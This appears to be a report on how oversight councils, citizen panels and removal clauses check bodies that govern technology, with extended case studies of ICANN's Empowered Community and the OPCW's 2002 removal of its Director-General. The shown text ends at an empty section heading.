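# Checks on bodies that govern advanced technology: oversight councils, citizen review and the removal of officials

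## What these checks are and how to tell whether one works

Governments, companies and professions often deal with a dangerous or valuable technology by giving one organisation power over it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants around the world. In the United States, commissions regulate nuclear power, broadcasting and trade. A few AI companies have set up boards or trusts to hold their managers to a public purpose, and a proposed AI treaty would create an international body. In this report, "governing body" means any organisation of this kind, and "charter" means its founding text, whether a treaty, a statute or a set of bylaws.

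Most charters provide for someone to watch the governing body, question it and remove its officials. Some of these checks have stopped decisions or ended officials' careers. Others exist in the charter but cannot change a decision that those in power want to take.

### Why the controllers need controlling

The people who run a governing body usually know far more about the technology than the public or the politicians who rely on them. Political scientists treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another, holds information that the other cannot easily see, and may want something different. Hiring a supervisor does not make the problem go away. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on the control of AI laboratories, point out that the supervisor may depend on the same organisation for information, access and expertise. They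 cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft whose regulator let the manufacturer check its own work; two crashes killed 346 people. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedies they propose.)

Some decisions are also hard to undo. Once a developer has published the weights of an AI model, nobody can recall them, although a regulator can still fine the company years later. Even a thorough check comes too late if it begins after such a decision.

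The people who appoint officials could in principle discipline them, but they often share the officials' interests. The OPCW's member states run it through its Executive Council and are also the states it inspects. A ministry that appoints a safety regulator may want the regulated industry to grow. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that whoever appointed an official will want to know what that official has done.

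### Three kinds of check

An oversight council is a standing group of appointed members who review what the governing body does. Because its members stay in place, they can follow a programme for years, read confidential files and notice when this year's explanation contradicts last year's.

A citizen panel is a group of people from outside an organisation and its profession who review the organisation's decisions. Its members, such as residents or patients, have no career in the field to protect, and they are less likely to share the assumptions about acceptable risk that specialists who trained together tend to hold. They can also tell officials whether the people affected by a decision accept it, which an expert council can only guess.

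Disciplinary removal is the power to dismiss an official for what he or she has done. A council or panel, as such, cannot take power away from the person who misused it. Recall is a related device that lets the people who chose an official or a whole board, or the people the board serves, end the term early.

Removing an official changes who decides but may leave the bad decision standing. It also requires identifying who was responsible, and outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what when decisions in large organisations pass through many committees and desks. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of how officials answer for their conduct, calls this the problem of many hands. Dismissing everyone avoids the problem but punishes the members who objected, and Bovens thinks collective blame suits only special cases such as small collegiate bodies. The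 European Parliament can force the whole European Commission to resign if a motion wins two-thirds of the votes cast and those votes represent a majority of Parliament's members.

The organisation under review often decides what a citizen panel may discuss. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) found that technology companies tend to control when the public takes part, which questions are open and which recommendations count as feasible. Bovens distinguishes this kind of consultation from accountability. He considers officials accountable when they have to explain their conduct to someone who can question and judge them, and when they may face consequences. He doubts that all public panels meet this test, because many lack the means to judge or sanction.

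The consequences can come from someone other than the checker, though. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public authorities, can rarely enforce their findings, but they report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister, who can put pressure on the agency. An advisory council can also work as a check, but only if someone with power has a reason to act on its advice.

### Five questions to put to a charter

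The same five questions apply to a council, a panel or a removal clause:

1. Appointment: who chooses the checkers, and for how long?
2. Information: what may they see, and who can refuse them?
3. Powers: may they advise, delay or veto?
4. Removal: who can dismiss officials, including the checkers themselves, on what grounds and by what procedure?
5. Durability: who controls the money, the amendments and the quorum, meaning the number of members who must be present or in office before a body may act?

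An invented clause shows how much turns on the wording. Suppose that an international technology agency has a Director-General, a Board that supervises daily business, and an Assembly of all its member states. A weak draft of its oversight article might read:

> The Director-General appoints an Oversight Council of seven members for renewable two-year terms. The Council may request any information the Director-General considers relevant, and may advise the Board. The Board may dismiss a Council member at any time, and the Director-General by unanimous vote. Five members in office form a quorum. The Board sets the Council's budget each year and may amend this article by simple majority.

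A stronger draft would keep the same council and change almost everything around it:

> The Assembly elects an Oversight Council of seven members, by a two-thirds majority, for single terms of seven years. The Council has access to every document, site and employee of the agency, and a tribunal may enforce that access. The Council may suspend a decision for ninety days, during which the Assembly may reverse it. The Assembly may remove the Director-General or a member of the Council by a two-thirds majority, only for incapacity or serious misconduct, and only after the tribunal has found the charge proved. Members stay in office until their successors take over. The Council receives a fixed share of the agency's budget. The Assembly may amend this article only by two-thirds majorities at two successive annual sessions.

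Several of these phrases follow the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019). The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, wrote the principles for ombudsmen, but they also suit other oversight bodies. It prefers election by a qualified majority of parliament, for a term longer than that of the appointing body, and ideally for a single term of at least seven years. These rules help avoid the problem in the weak draft, where a council member who wants a second term has two years to please the Director-General.

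The weak draft lets the person under review select the evidence. The Venice Commission asks for a legally enforceable right to all relevant documents, including confidential ones, as well as access to buildings and the power to interview officials. Without these powers, a council might first learn of a decision from a newspaper, when the agency may already have carried it out and it is too late to suspend.

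It isn't obvious which powers a check should have. The Venice Commission goes no further than the power to make recommendations, along with a legal right to demand a reply within a set time and a duty to publish reports. That can be enough where a parliament reads the reports and acts on them. A veto is stronger, but it gives the final decision to people who may never have to answer for what they blocked, and Bovens warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies". A power to delay is stronger than a recommendation but weaker than a veto. It suits decisions that are hard to reverse, because it gives others time to act while they still can.

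Readers are most likely to skim over durability, but a hostile board would probably start there. Under the weak draft, the Director-General can disable the council without abolishing it by leaving three of the seven seats empty, because the four remaining members cannot meet the quorum of five. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has recorded similar tactics against ombudsmen in many of its member states: long delays in appointing them, unjustified budget cuts and audits, obstacles to seeing files, and parliaments that refused to consider their reports. The stronger draft blocks two of these tactics by keeping members in office until successors arrive and setting the budget as a fixed share, but it cannot ensure that anyone reads the council's reports.

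### Removal for cause, removal at will

Removal at will is dismissal for any reason or none, while removal for cause is dismissal only on grounds that the charter names. In American statutes, the usual grounds are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The US Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* explains that a fixed term alone may discourage a president from dismissing an official but does not prevent it, and that officials without further protection may remain under close presidential direction. For-cause clauses typically exclude policy disagreement as a ground for removal. A fixed term combined with a for-cause clause has inhibited removal more clearly than a term alone.

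Even so, lawyers read the same few words in very different ways. Sunstein and Vermeule (2021), in *Presidential Review*, read the American formula as letting the president review what the commissioners do and remedy legal delinquency. *The Three Permissions*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats the grounds as narrow exceptions to a secure term. On its reading, neglect and malfeasance mean failing to carry out the office faithfully, inefficiency means waste and ineptitude, and disobeying a presidential directive is not a ground for removal. A drafter who wants to protect officials from orders would do better to say so explicitly than to rely on the customary phrase. Even explicit wording is not always enough, because the US Supreme Court upheld protection against removal in *Humphrey's Ex'r v. United States* (1935) but overruled that decision in June 2026.

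These disputes stem from a dilemma that no drafting can remove. Making officials harder to dismiss protects those who use their powers properly, but it also helps those who abuse their powers stay in office. On a board of fifteen, for example, a simple majority rule lets eight hostile members dismiss an honest official. A two-thirds rule raises that number to ten, but a corrupt official then needs only six supporters to stay in office. If dismissal requires a unanimous vote, one supporter is enough.

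The dilemma applies to the checkers too. In the United States, inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments. After several lost their posts in 2020, a bipartisan group of senators asked President Trump for a fuller explanation, and the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have allowed removal only for listed reasons such as malfeasance or abuse of authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. Company councils have been weaker still. Cohen and Suzor recount that Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner. They conclude that protection from arbitrary dismissal is critical, but they want checkers to be only "semi-autonomous", with enough independence to do the work while remaining open to scrutiny.

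Drafters can at least separate finding misconduct from voting on removal. In the stronger draft above, a tribunal has to find misconduct before the Assembly votes, so a hostile majority cannot simply announce that a ground exists. A single fixed term also helps, because even a bad official who survives every vote eventually has to leave. Neither device provides a way to remove a bad tribunal. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this problem in their own proposal, writing that "there is no last checker, only the next one".

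### When nobody uses the power

If the council never suspends a decision in ten years, it is hard to tell from outside whether it works. Its members may be so formidable that officials bring them only sound decisions, or everyone may know that they are unable to act.

There is a serious case that checks work by deterrence. Bovens ties accountability to the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, and notes that many officials anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* applies this idea to the US Congress, arguing that committees steer agencies quietly through budgets and appointments and save hearings for agencies that get out of hand. Few hearings could then mean tight control, but they could also mean that Congress has stopped paying attention, and the number of hearings alone doesn't show which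 is true.

A better test is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member state demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state. According to *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021), the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the visit only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This power checks states, not the OPCW's own officials, but it shows how long a check can go unused. No state requested a challenge inspection in the quarter-century after the treaty took effect in 1997.

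Deterrence does not explain the lack of requests for challenge inspections, because there have been several confirmed uses of chemical weapons, most notably in the Syrian war. Governments responded to them by creating new investigative bodies outside the treaty's own procedures. When the United States and its allies struck Syrian sites in April 2018, Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked why Washington had not requested an inspection if it knew enough to choose targets. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines his question. The power to request an inspection may have discouraged some other government from cheating, but it did not deter attacks in Syria. The legal obstacles to using it there were low, but no state was willing to make the request.

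The longer an inspection power goes unused, the harder it can become to use. Bertha describes a fear that with each year that passes, a first inspection would attract more political and media attention and cause more embarrassment if inspectors found nothing conclusive, until the power loses its credibility. Partly for this reason, the Arms Control Association (2021) has urged states to set a precedent.

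A few kinds of evidence help to tell a deterrent from a dead letter:

- Whether the forbidden conduct happened anyway. Known abuses that drew no response count heavily against deterrence.
- Whether officials changed their plans before any formal step. Withdrawn proposals and amended drafts are the traces that deterrence ought to leave, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, which they consider more telling than the number of stops.
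- Whether the checkers use their lesser powers. A council that regularly demands documents and gets them is in a different position from one whose letters go unanswered.
- Whether the power could be used tomorrow, with enough members in office, money to pay the staff and a right of access that someone will enforce.
- What happened when the power lapsed or first arrived. If officials behave no differently without it, it was probably not restraining them.

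None of these is conclusive alone. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. But it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Anyone who had looked only at its use of the lesser powers would have concluded that the supervision was working.

Rehearsals help with the fourth item on the list. OPCW staff have run mock challenge inspections with member states' help, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) continues a series of readiness reports that member states asked for. An exercise can show that inspectors are able to deploy at short notice, but not that a government will ever request an inspection.

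## ICANN: a charter that lets the community remove the board

ICANN is a nonprofit corporation in California that coordinates the names and numbers computers use to find one another on the internet. It approves the endings of web addresses, such as .org, signs contracts with the organisations that run them, and allocates blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate what people publish, but if it dropped an ending from the root zone, the master list of these endings, almost every address under that ending would stop working.

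Until 2016 the United States government oversaw these decisions. ICANN did the core technical work, known as the IANA functions (after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority), under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Department officials approved each change to the root zone and could have given the contract to someone else. Other governments had long disliked one country having this role. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role if the internet community produced a plan that did not put another government or an intergovernmental body in its place. The contract ended on 1 October 2016.

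The board would then have answered to nobody. ICANN had no shareholders or members, and the groups that chose its directors could not dismiss them before their terms ended. While the contract lasted, someone could at least take the work away from a board that behaved badly.

### Members or a designator

A working group drawn from ICANN's communities began designing a replacement in late 2014. Its first drafts proposed that ICANN have members, and by August 2015 the plan was for a single member through which the community would act. A draft from this stage, on ICANN's community site, describes a "Community Mechanism as Sole Member" that would automatically confirm a group's decision to remove the director that group had appointed.

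The board objected to the single-member model. Members of a California nonprofit have statutory rights that bylaws cannot fully remove, including the right to sue on the corporation's behalf and to vote on dissolving it. Directors feared that an untested body with those rights could destabilise ICANN while the US government was deciding whether to give up its oversight. At a meeting in Dublin in October 2015, the working group dropped the single member and settled on a "sole designator" instead.

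Under California law, a designator is a party that the bylaws authorise to choose directors. It can also remove the directors it chose, but any other power must be written into the bylaws. btw.media's *The empowered community that is not a member* notes that this arrangement does not include annual members' meetings or a general right to direct the corporation. The drafters therefore had to list the community's powers one by one, including a right to inspect records, which the statute gives to members but not to designators.

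Limiting the community to a list of powers made the new check easier for the board to accept, and the list kept the power that matters most for discipline, which is the power to remove directors. But the community has no reserve authority for problems the drafters didn't foresee. If the board makes a bad decision that the list doesn't cover, the community can only remove the directors who made it.

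### Five groups and nine powers

The designator is called the Empowered Community. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) set it up as a nonprofit association with no property, officers or employees. Five groups decide what it does:

- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which represents the five regional registries that distribute numerical addresses.
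- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for the managers of national endings such as .de.
- The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), where companies that run or sell domains sit alongside business and noncommercial users.
- The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which speaks for individual internet users.
- The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), made up of governments.

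Each group has an equal say, whatever its size. A small administration with one representative from each group relays notices but has no discretion.

The Number Resource Organization's *ICANN Empowered Community* lists nine powers:

1. Reject budgets, operating plans and strategic plans.
2. Reject ordinary ("standard") bylaw amendments.
3. Reject certain governance changes at PTI, the ICANN affiliate that performs the IANA functions.
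4. Approve amendments to the articles of incorporation and to "fundamental" bylaws, and sales of ICANN's main assets.
5. Recall the entire board.
6. Appoint and remove individual directors, other than the president.
7. Make the board look again when it has rejected recommendations from reviews of the IANA functions.
8. Start a community reconsideration request, mediation or an independent review.
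9. Inspect records and call for an investigation.

The Empowered Community's power to appoint directors is largely formal, because it must designate whomever the nominating bodies choose. A nominating committee picks eight of the sixteen voting directors. The ASO, the ccNSO and the GNSO pick two each, the At-Large community picks one, and the president has a seat by virtue of the job.

Before taking a seat, every director except the president signs a letter accepting that the community may remove him or her "at any time and for any reason". The letter also contains a resignation that takes effect automatically once the community makes a final decision, so a dismissed director has little to argue about in court. Because directors can be removed at will, the protection against abuse comes from the procedure and the number of groups that must agree.

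### From petition to decision

Any individual may petition one of the five groups to remove a director whom the nominating committee chose, subject to that group's own rules, and must give reasons. The group has 21 days to accept or reject the petition. Before accepting it, the group must invite the director and the board's chair to a conversation with the petitioner. If the group accepts the petition, it has seven more days to find another group that supports it. ICANN then convenes a public community forum, normally within 21 days, at which the director is expected to answer the complaint. The forum takes no vote. Afterwards the groups have 21 days to support the petition, object or abstain, and a group that does not reply counts as abstaining.

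The process can take up to ten weeks, or longer if the groups wait for the next ICANN meeting to hold the forum. If an attempt to remove a director fails after a forum, the director cannot face another attempt for the rest of the term.

Other decisions follow a similar process with different thresholds. The thresholds below come from the bylaws as amended in November 2023. The 2024 and 2026 amendments discussed later in this section concern other articles.

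| Decision | Who may accept the petition | Support needed to hold a forum | Support needed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the eight directors picked by the nominating committee | Any of the five groups | One other group | At least three groups in favour, no more than one against |
| Remove one of the seven directors picked by a particular group | Only that group | None from outside | A three-quarters majority inside that group |
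| Recall every director except the president | Any of the five groups | Two other groups | At least four groups in favour, no more than one against |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw amendment | Any of the five groups | One other group | At least three groups in favour, no more than one against |
| Reject a budget or plan | Any of the five groups | One other group | At least four groups in favour, no more than one against |
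| Approve a fundamental bylaw amendment | No petition needed | None | At least three groups in favour, no more than one against |

Suppose that the ASO, the ccNSO and the ALAC support removal, the GNSO objects and the GAC does not reply. That is enough to remove a director whom the nominating committee picked, but a recall of the whole board needs a fourth supporter. If the GAC also objects, the second objection blocks even the single director's removal. If the GAC instead supports the recall, it succeeds and fifteen directors lose their seats at once.

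The limit on objections has no effect in a recall, because once four of the five groups have voted in favour, only one is left to object. Two groups that fail to reply can stop a recall as effectively as two that vote against it.

The same three groups could also get around the recall threshold by filing eight separate petitions to remove all eight of the nominating committee's directors, who make up half the board. Each group could then remove its own nominees by an internal three-quarters vote, bringing the total to thirteen of the sixteen directors. The removal procedure does not rule this out, though it would be slow and conspicuous.

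During drafting, a working-group paper posted on ICANN's community site would have let two groups start a recall, provided that one was a supporting organisation. The adopted bylaws require three groups of any kind. The community must also name interim directors when it recalls the board, so that ICANN is not left without one, and designate permanent successors within 120 days.

If an independent panel finds that the board broke the bylaws while carrying out the GAC's consensus advice, the GAC loses its vote in a recall over the matter, and the recall needs only three supporters. This rule prevents governments from advising the board and then helping to decide whether the board was right to follow that advice.

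The board can also remove its own members. Three-quarters of all directors, or twelve of the sixteen, may dismiss a colleague without giving a cause, and the Empowered Community must then consent "without deliberation". A lone dissenter therefore can't count on the community for protection, even if the group that nominated the dissenter is satisfied.

If the board refused to leave, the community could go to court. ICANN has agreed not to dispute the community's legal standing or argue that the community should have tried reconsideration or independent review first.

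### Complaints, records and independent review

Removal is a clumsy remedy for a single bad decision, and a business that has lost a contract has no vote in the Empowered Community. ICANN's bylaws give outsiders other ways to challenge a decision.

A person or organisation harmed by a decision may file a reconsideration request, usually within 30 days. The request must argue that the board or staff contradicted ICANN's mission or policies, ignored material information or relied on false information. In most cases the ombudsman evaluates the request first. A board committee then makes a non-binding recommendation, and the full board decides within 135 days. Directors must publish their reasons and hand over most of their briefing papers, but they still rule on complaints about their own conduct.

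The ombudsman is supposed to assess complaints of unfair treatment independently, with access to the internal records that a complaint requires. But the board appoints the ombudsman for two years, decides whether to renew the term, and sets the office's budget. The Venice Commission recommends a long single term instead. The ombudsman has some protection, because dismissal requires a three-quarters vote of the whole board and the president must pass on the office's budget request unchanged. The ombudsman can't order a remedy or support a lawsuit against ICANN.

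The community's right to inspect ICANN's records is limited. Any of the five groups may ask to see accounting books and the minutes of the board and its committees, for a purpose connected with the group's role. These records may show that directors approved a contract but not what staff told them about it. If three groups together certify a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement, ICANN has to hire an independent firm to investigate.

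The Independent Review Process is the strongest of these routes because the board does not decide the outcome. Someone harmed by an ICANN decision may claim that it violated the articles or bylaws. Three arbitrators hear the case. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. The bylaws provide for a standing pool of at least seven arbitrators, who serve fixed five-year terms and can be removed only for corruption, misuse of position, fraud or crime. The board confirms the pool's members but may not unreasonably withhold confirmation. If no pool exists, the parties choose arbitrators from elsewhere.

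The panel examines the facts afresh, but it must defer to the board's reasonable business judgment when a claim concerns the directors' fiduciary duties. Its decision is binding, and a court can enforce it. ICANN pays the administrative costs, but claimants normally pay their own lawyers, so many people cannot afford to bring a claim. When the Empowered Community brings a case, ICANN pays all the costs, including the community's legal fees.

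In July 2016, Nu Dotco won an auction for the right to run the .web domain with a bid of $135 million. The money came from Verisign, which runs .com. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that Nu Dotco had broken the rules by concealing this arrangement, and began an independent review in November 2018. The panel ruled two and a half years later, in May 2021, although ICANN's bylaws set a target of six months.

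The panel agreed with Afilias that ICANN had failed to apply its policies objectively and fairly, because it had moved towards a contract with Nu Dotco without deciding whether the complaint was justified. But the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or award .web to Afilias, and left those decisions to ICANN. The board referred the question to a committee and concluded in April 2023 that Nu Dotco had broken no rule. Afilias, by then renamed Altanovo, started a second review.

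A binding panel could establish a violation and delay the contract, yet the board still made the decision that Afilias cared about. This is because the bylaws let a panel declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend a pause while the board considers the ruling, but do not let arbitrators run the domain name system. That limit is reasonable, but it means a claimant can win its case without improving its position.

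### The sale of .org

The largest public fight since American supervision ended was over .org, the domain ending that many charities use. The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit that belongs to the Internet Society, runs .org under a contract with ICANN. In June 2019 ICANN renewed the contract and removed the limit on price increases, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, asked ICANN to reconsider, but the board refused.

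In November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private investment firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and digital rights groups protested that a company with investors to repay would have a strong incentive to raise prices, or to comply when a government wanted a critic's website taken down. Ethos offered to cap price increases for some years and to create a stewardship council with a veto over some of the registry's policies. Critics doubted that the council would be independent.

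The registry contract required ICANN's consent for the sale because it was a change of control. The Empowered Community can reject budgets, plans and bylaw amendments, but it has no vote on registry contracts. Its members could lobby the board or threaten to remove directors.

The decisive pressure seems to have come from California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofit corporations in the state. He demanded documents about the sale in January 2020, and on 15 April he urged ICANN to reject it. The board refused its consent on 30 April, citing the $360 million of debt that the deal would bring and the conversion of a public-interest nonprofit into a business that would serve its investors.

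The case is weak evidence that fear of a recall changed anyone's vote. The directors had signed resignation letters and eventually did what the protesters wanted, which is consistent with deterrence, but no removal petition is known to have been under way. Two weeks before the vote, an official with legal power over the corporation had told the directors in writing what he expected. He could also demand papers well beyond the accounts and minutes open to the community. Public protest probably mattered too.

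### Amendments that the board cannot make alone

The community's most regular work is deciding on changes to the bylaws. Some bylaws are "fundamental", including those on ICANN's mission, the independent review and the Empowered Community itself. Three-quarters of all directors must vote to amend one, and then at least three of the five groups must approve the change, with no more than one objecting. An ordinary amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the directors and takes effect unless the community rejects it.

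If the five groups do nothing, a fundamental amendment fails but an ordinary one passes. A board that wanted to weaken the recall procedure would therefore have to win over three groups, while it could change an ordinary bylaw if the groups were too busy or divided to reject the change.

The groups have used the approval power repeatedly. In *Empowered Community Approval Notice*, Sahin (2023) sent ICANN the administration's correspondence on amendments to the rules for reviewing the IANA functions. The Number Resource Organization's *Notice of Board Approval of Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (2024) opened the process for changing the reconsideration and independent review articles to account for ICANN's grant programme.

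The community forum of 11 June 2026, in Seville, covered two more amendments, which the board had approved on 3 May. The first concerned the Customer Standing Committee, which monitors how well ICANN's affiliate performs the naming part of the IANA functions. The committee has four members, and all of them must attend for a quorum. The amendment would allow alternates and have reviewers assess the committee's effectiveness every five years instead of every three. The second amendment would change the timing of the separate reviews of the naming function, which take place every five years. ICANN would count the five years from the delivery of the last report instead of the start of the last review. According to the transcript published by ICANN (2026), a staff lawyer explained that the old method left only about three and a half years to carry out recommendations before the next review began.

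Nobody at the forum opposed either change. One participant asked whether alternates might rotate too often, and the lawyer replied that the committee's own charter could deal with that. The groups then had until 2 July to decide. CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026) reports that the ASO backed both amendments after finding that they had no practical effect on its registries.

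A more contentious amendment had stopped being a community issue two days before the forum opened. Besides the reviews of the IANA functions, ICANN's bylaws require periodic "Specific Reviews", including one of ICANN's own accountability and transparency. Teams of up to 21 community members carry them out and can see internal documents, and ICANN must justify any refusal. On 3 May the board had also approved an amendment to temporarily pause and reset these reviews, as the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) describes. This was an ordinary amendment, so it would pass unless the community stopped it.

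The ALAC tried to stop it on 29 May with its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026). In a letter of 1 June asking the other groups for support, the ALAC (2026) objected to the precedent and to the much longer timelines, and suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". It needed one other group to join it, but the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that none did before the deadline on 9 June.

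The board therefore needed three groups' approval to lengthen the interval between reviews of a four-member committee, but it could pause the reviews of its own accountability as long as those groups did not object. The drafters in 2016 had good reason to keep the list of fundamental bylaws short, since an organisation that has to hold a forum over every change will soon avoid making changes. But they left out one of the few ways the community can see ICANN's internal papers.

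### Why nobody has recalled the board

The community is not known to have removed a director, and no recall petition is known to have reached a forum. ICANN must publish removal and recall petitions and the notices that follow, so a completed removal would be hard to miss.

The threat of removal may influence the board without being carried out. The board puts its proposals out for public comment, and directors may drop the ones that would provoke a petition. The fundamental amendments of 2026 are weak evidence of this. They began as recommendations from review teams, and the board adopted them exactly as it had published them for comment, which gave the community no reason for a recall. But the changes were uncontroversial, and a board with no fear of removal would probably have adopted them too. The board's refusal of the .org sale is a better candidate for the threat's influence, but the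 attorney general's letter is a simpler explanation.

A recall may also be too difficult. Four groups with very different interests have to agree, and some find it hard to decide anything quickly. The ASO's representative acts only when all five members of the Number Resource Organization's executive council agree, so one reluctant member can stop it from acting. If the governments also fail to agree on a position, the recall fails even if everyone else wants it.

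The deadlines are also short. In 2026 the other groups had about a week to respond to the ALAC's letter. According to the GNSO Council's *Final Proposed Agenda 2026-06-07* (2026), the council had to decide by 7 June, the twenty-seventh day after the board's notice and six days after the ALAC asked for help. But the council had known about the amendment since May, and a group that cared strongly could have prepared.

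The high thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because the known petitions failed before reaching them. In June 2025 the ALAC asked the community to seek reconsideration of board resolutions from the previous month. btw.media reports that this petition and the one in 2026 both ended for lack of a second supporter. That is the lowest requirement in the procedure, and a group that can't find one ally would not find three under easier rules. A group needs no allies to remove a director it nominated, but no group has done that either.

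Disagreement or indifference among the groups fits this record better than a fearful board or thresholds that are too high. The ALAC may have been the only group that thought the pause was worth contesting. Avri Doria, a former ICANN director, told the Seville forum that she had taken part in several unsuccessful appeals to the Empowered Community but was still glad the mechanism existed.

A group that has lost confidence in its nominee can also wait for the director's three-year term to end and choose someone else, which is easier than removal because it requires no petition or public forum. Five of the fifteen seats open to removal come up every year. This is adequate for a director who is merely disappointing, but waiting for the next annual meeting would not help if the board were about to do something irreversible. The community would then have to attempt its first recall under pressure,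 with groups that have recently struggled to agree on much smaller steps.

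## The chemical weapons agency: a director-general removed by member states in 2002

In April 2002, the member states of the OPCW, the agency that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, dismissed its director-general three years before his term was due to end. The convention contains no procedure for removing the agency's head, unlike ICANN's bylaws, which contain a detailed procedure for removing directors that nobody is known to have completed. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful fifteen months later, after a successor had taken over.

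The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and obliges states that have them to destroy them. The OPCW's inspectors watch the destruction and visit chemical plants. Article VIII of the Convention divides the organisation into three parts. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the highest body. The Conference elects 41 states to the Executive Council, which supervises the daily work. A Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

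The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. Without these rules, a Director-General who feared dismissal by a powerful member might avoid sending inspectors to that country.

Article VIII does not mention dismissal. In March 2002 the OPCW's legal adviser, who worked for the Director-General whose job was at stake, argued that because of this omission the Conference could not cut an appointment short, though it could decline to renew one (*Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion*, 2002). The United States relied instead on a general clause that lets the Conference take decisions on any question related to the Convention. Both readings are plausible, and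 because the drafters had not settled the question, governments had to argue about it during a crisis.

### The charges and the reply

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since 1997. In May 2000 the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early and with American support, for a term due to end in May 2005. Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, dates the campaign against him to late January 2002. The United States, along with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, first asked Brazil to help secure his departure. When that failed, American officials asked Bustani to resign, and he refused.

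The United States said that Bustani had damaged the OPCW and would not listen to its members. It circulated a paper with about thirty complaints, including poor financial management and low staff morale. A State Department spokesman said that the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of the inspections it had planned for the year. According to the paper, Bustani had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five states that had complained to him. He had also offered inspectors to the UN agencies dealing with Iraq's weapons, despite objections from member states. A US official told Brugger that the last straw was an attempt to remove Bustani's Australian deputy, John Gee.

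The Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* reproduces the speech in which Donald Mahley, the US representative, put this case to the member states. Mahley said the Council had discussed management problems at almost all of its 28 meetings, so if Bustani claimed to have had no warning, "he was not listening". Bustani liked to say he had 145 bosses, one for each member state, but Mahley thought he did not act as though he was accountable to any of them.

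Mahley also quoted from a document that he said only the United States had received, on 5 April. In it, Bustani offered to appoint an American chosen by Washington as his deputy if this would make a special session unnecessary. On the same day, Bustani had written to every foreign minister that he could not give special treatment to the largest contributors. The United States rejected the offer, and Mahley presented it as proof that Bustani's defence of his independence was insincere.

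Bustani answered the charges point by point in a paper attached to the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). He wrote that auditors had never reported financial mismanagement and that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by the US government. He blamed the cuts in inspections on small budgets and late payments, including €1.6 million that the United States still owed. He said he could not have ordered punitive inspections because every inspection plan needed four signatures. He also argued that encouraging Iraq to join the Convention was part of his mandate, since the Conference had told him to seek universal membership.

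He offered to let any independent body investigate his conduct, and suggested that the UN Secretary-General could help arrange it. The United States declined.

Outside observers disagreed about the removal. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a verification research centre in London. He called the American campaign "ham fisted" and partly blamed unpaid US dues for the OPCW's condition, but he also thought the organisation's management and transparency needed much improvement. Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organisation, found no legal grounds for dismissal, such as corruption or disobeying the Conference, in the thirty complaints. He traced about a quarter of them to an inadequate budget.

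Scott's verdict seems too generous to Bustani. He abused his power if he threatened to inspect factories as punishment for criticism, or if he offered a senior post in exchange for keeping his job. The offer, if Mahley quoted it accurately, also shows the pressure that the Convention's drafters wanted to prevent, since Bustani was ready to let a government choose his deputy because he expected it to end his career.

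The United States also had financial leverage, because it paid 22 per cent of the budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002) records Bustani telling member states that €6 million of that year's US contribution was unpaid and asking them, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?"

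### Two votes under two counting rules

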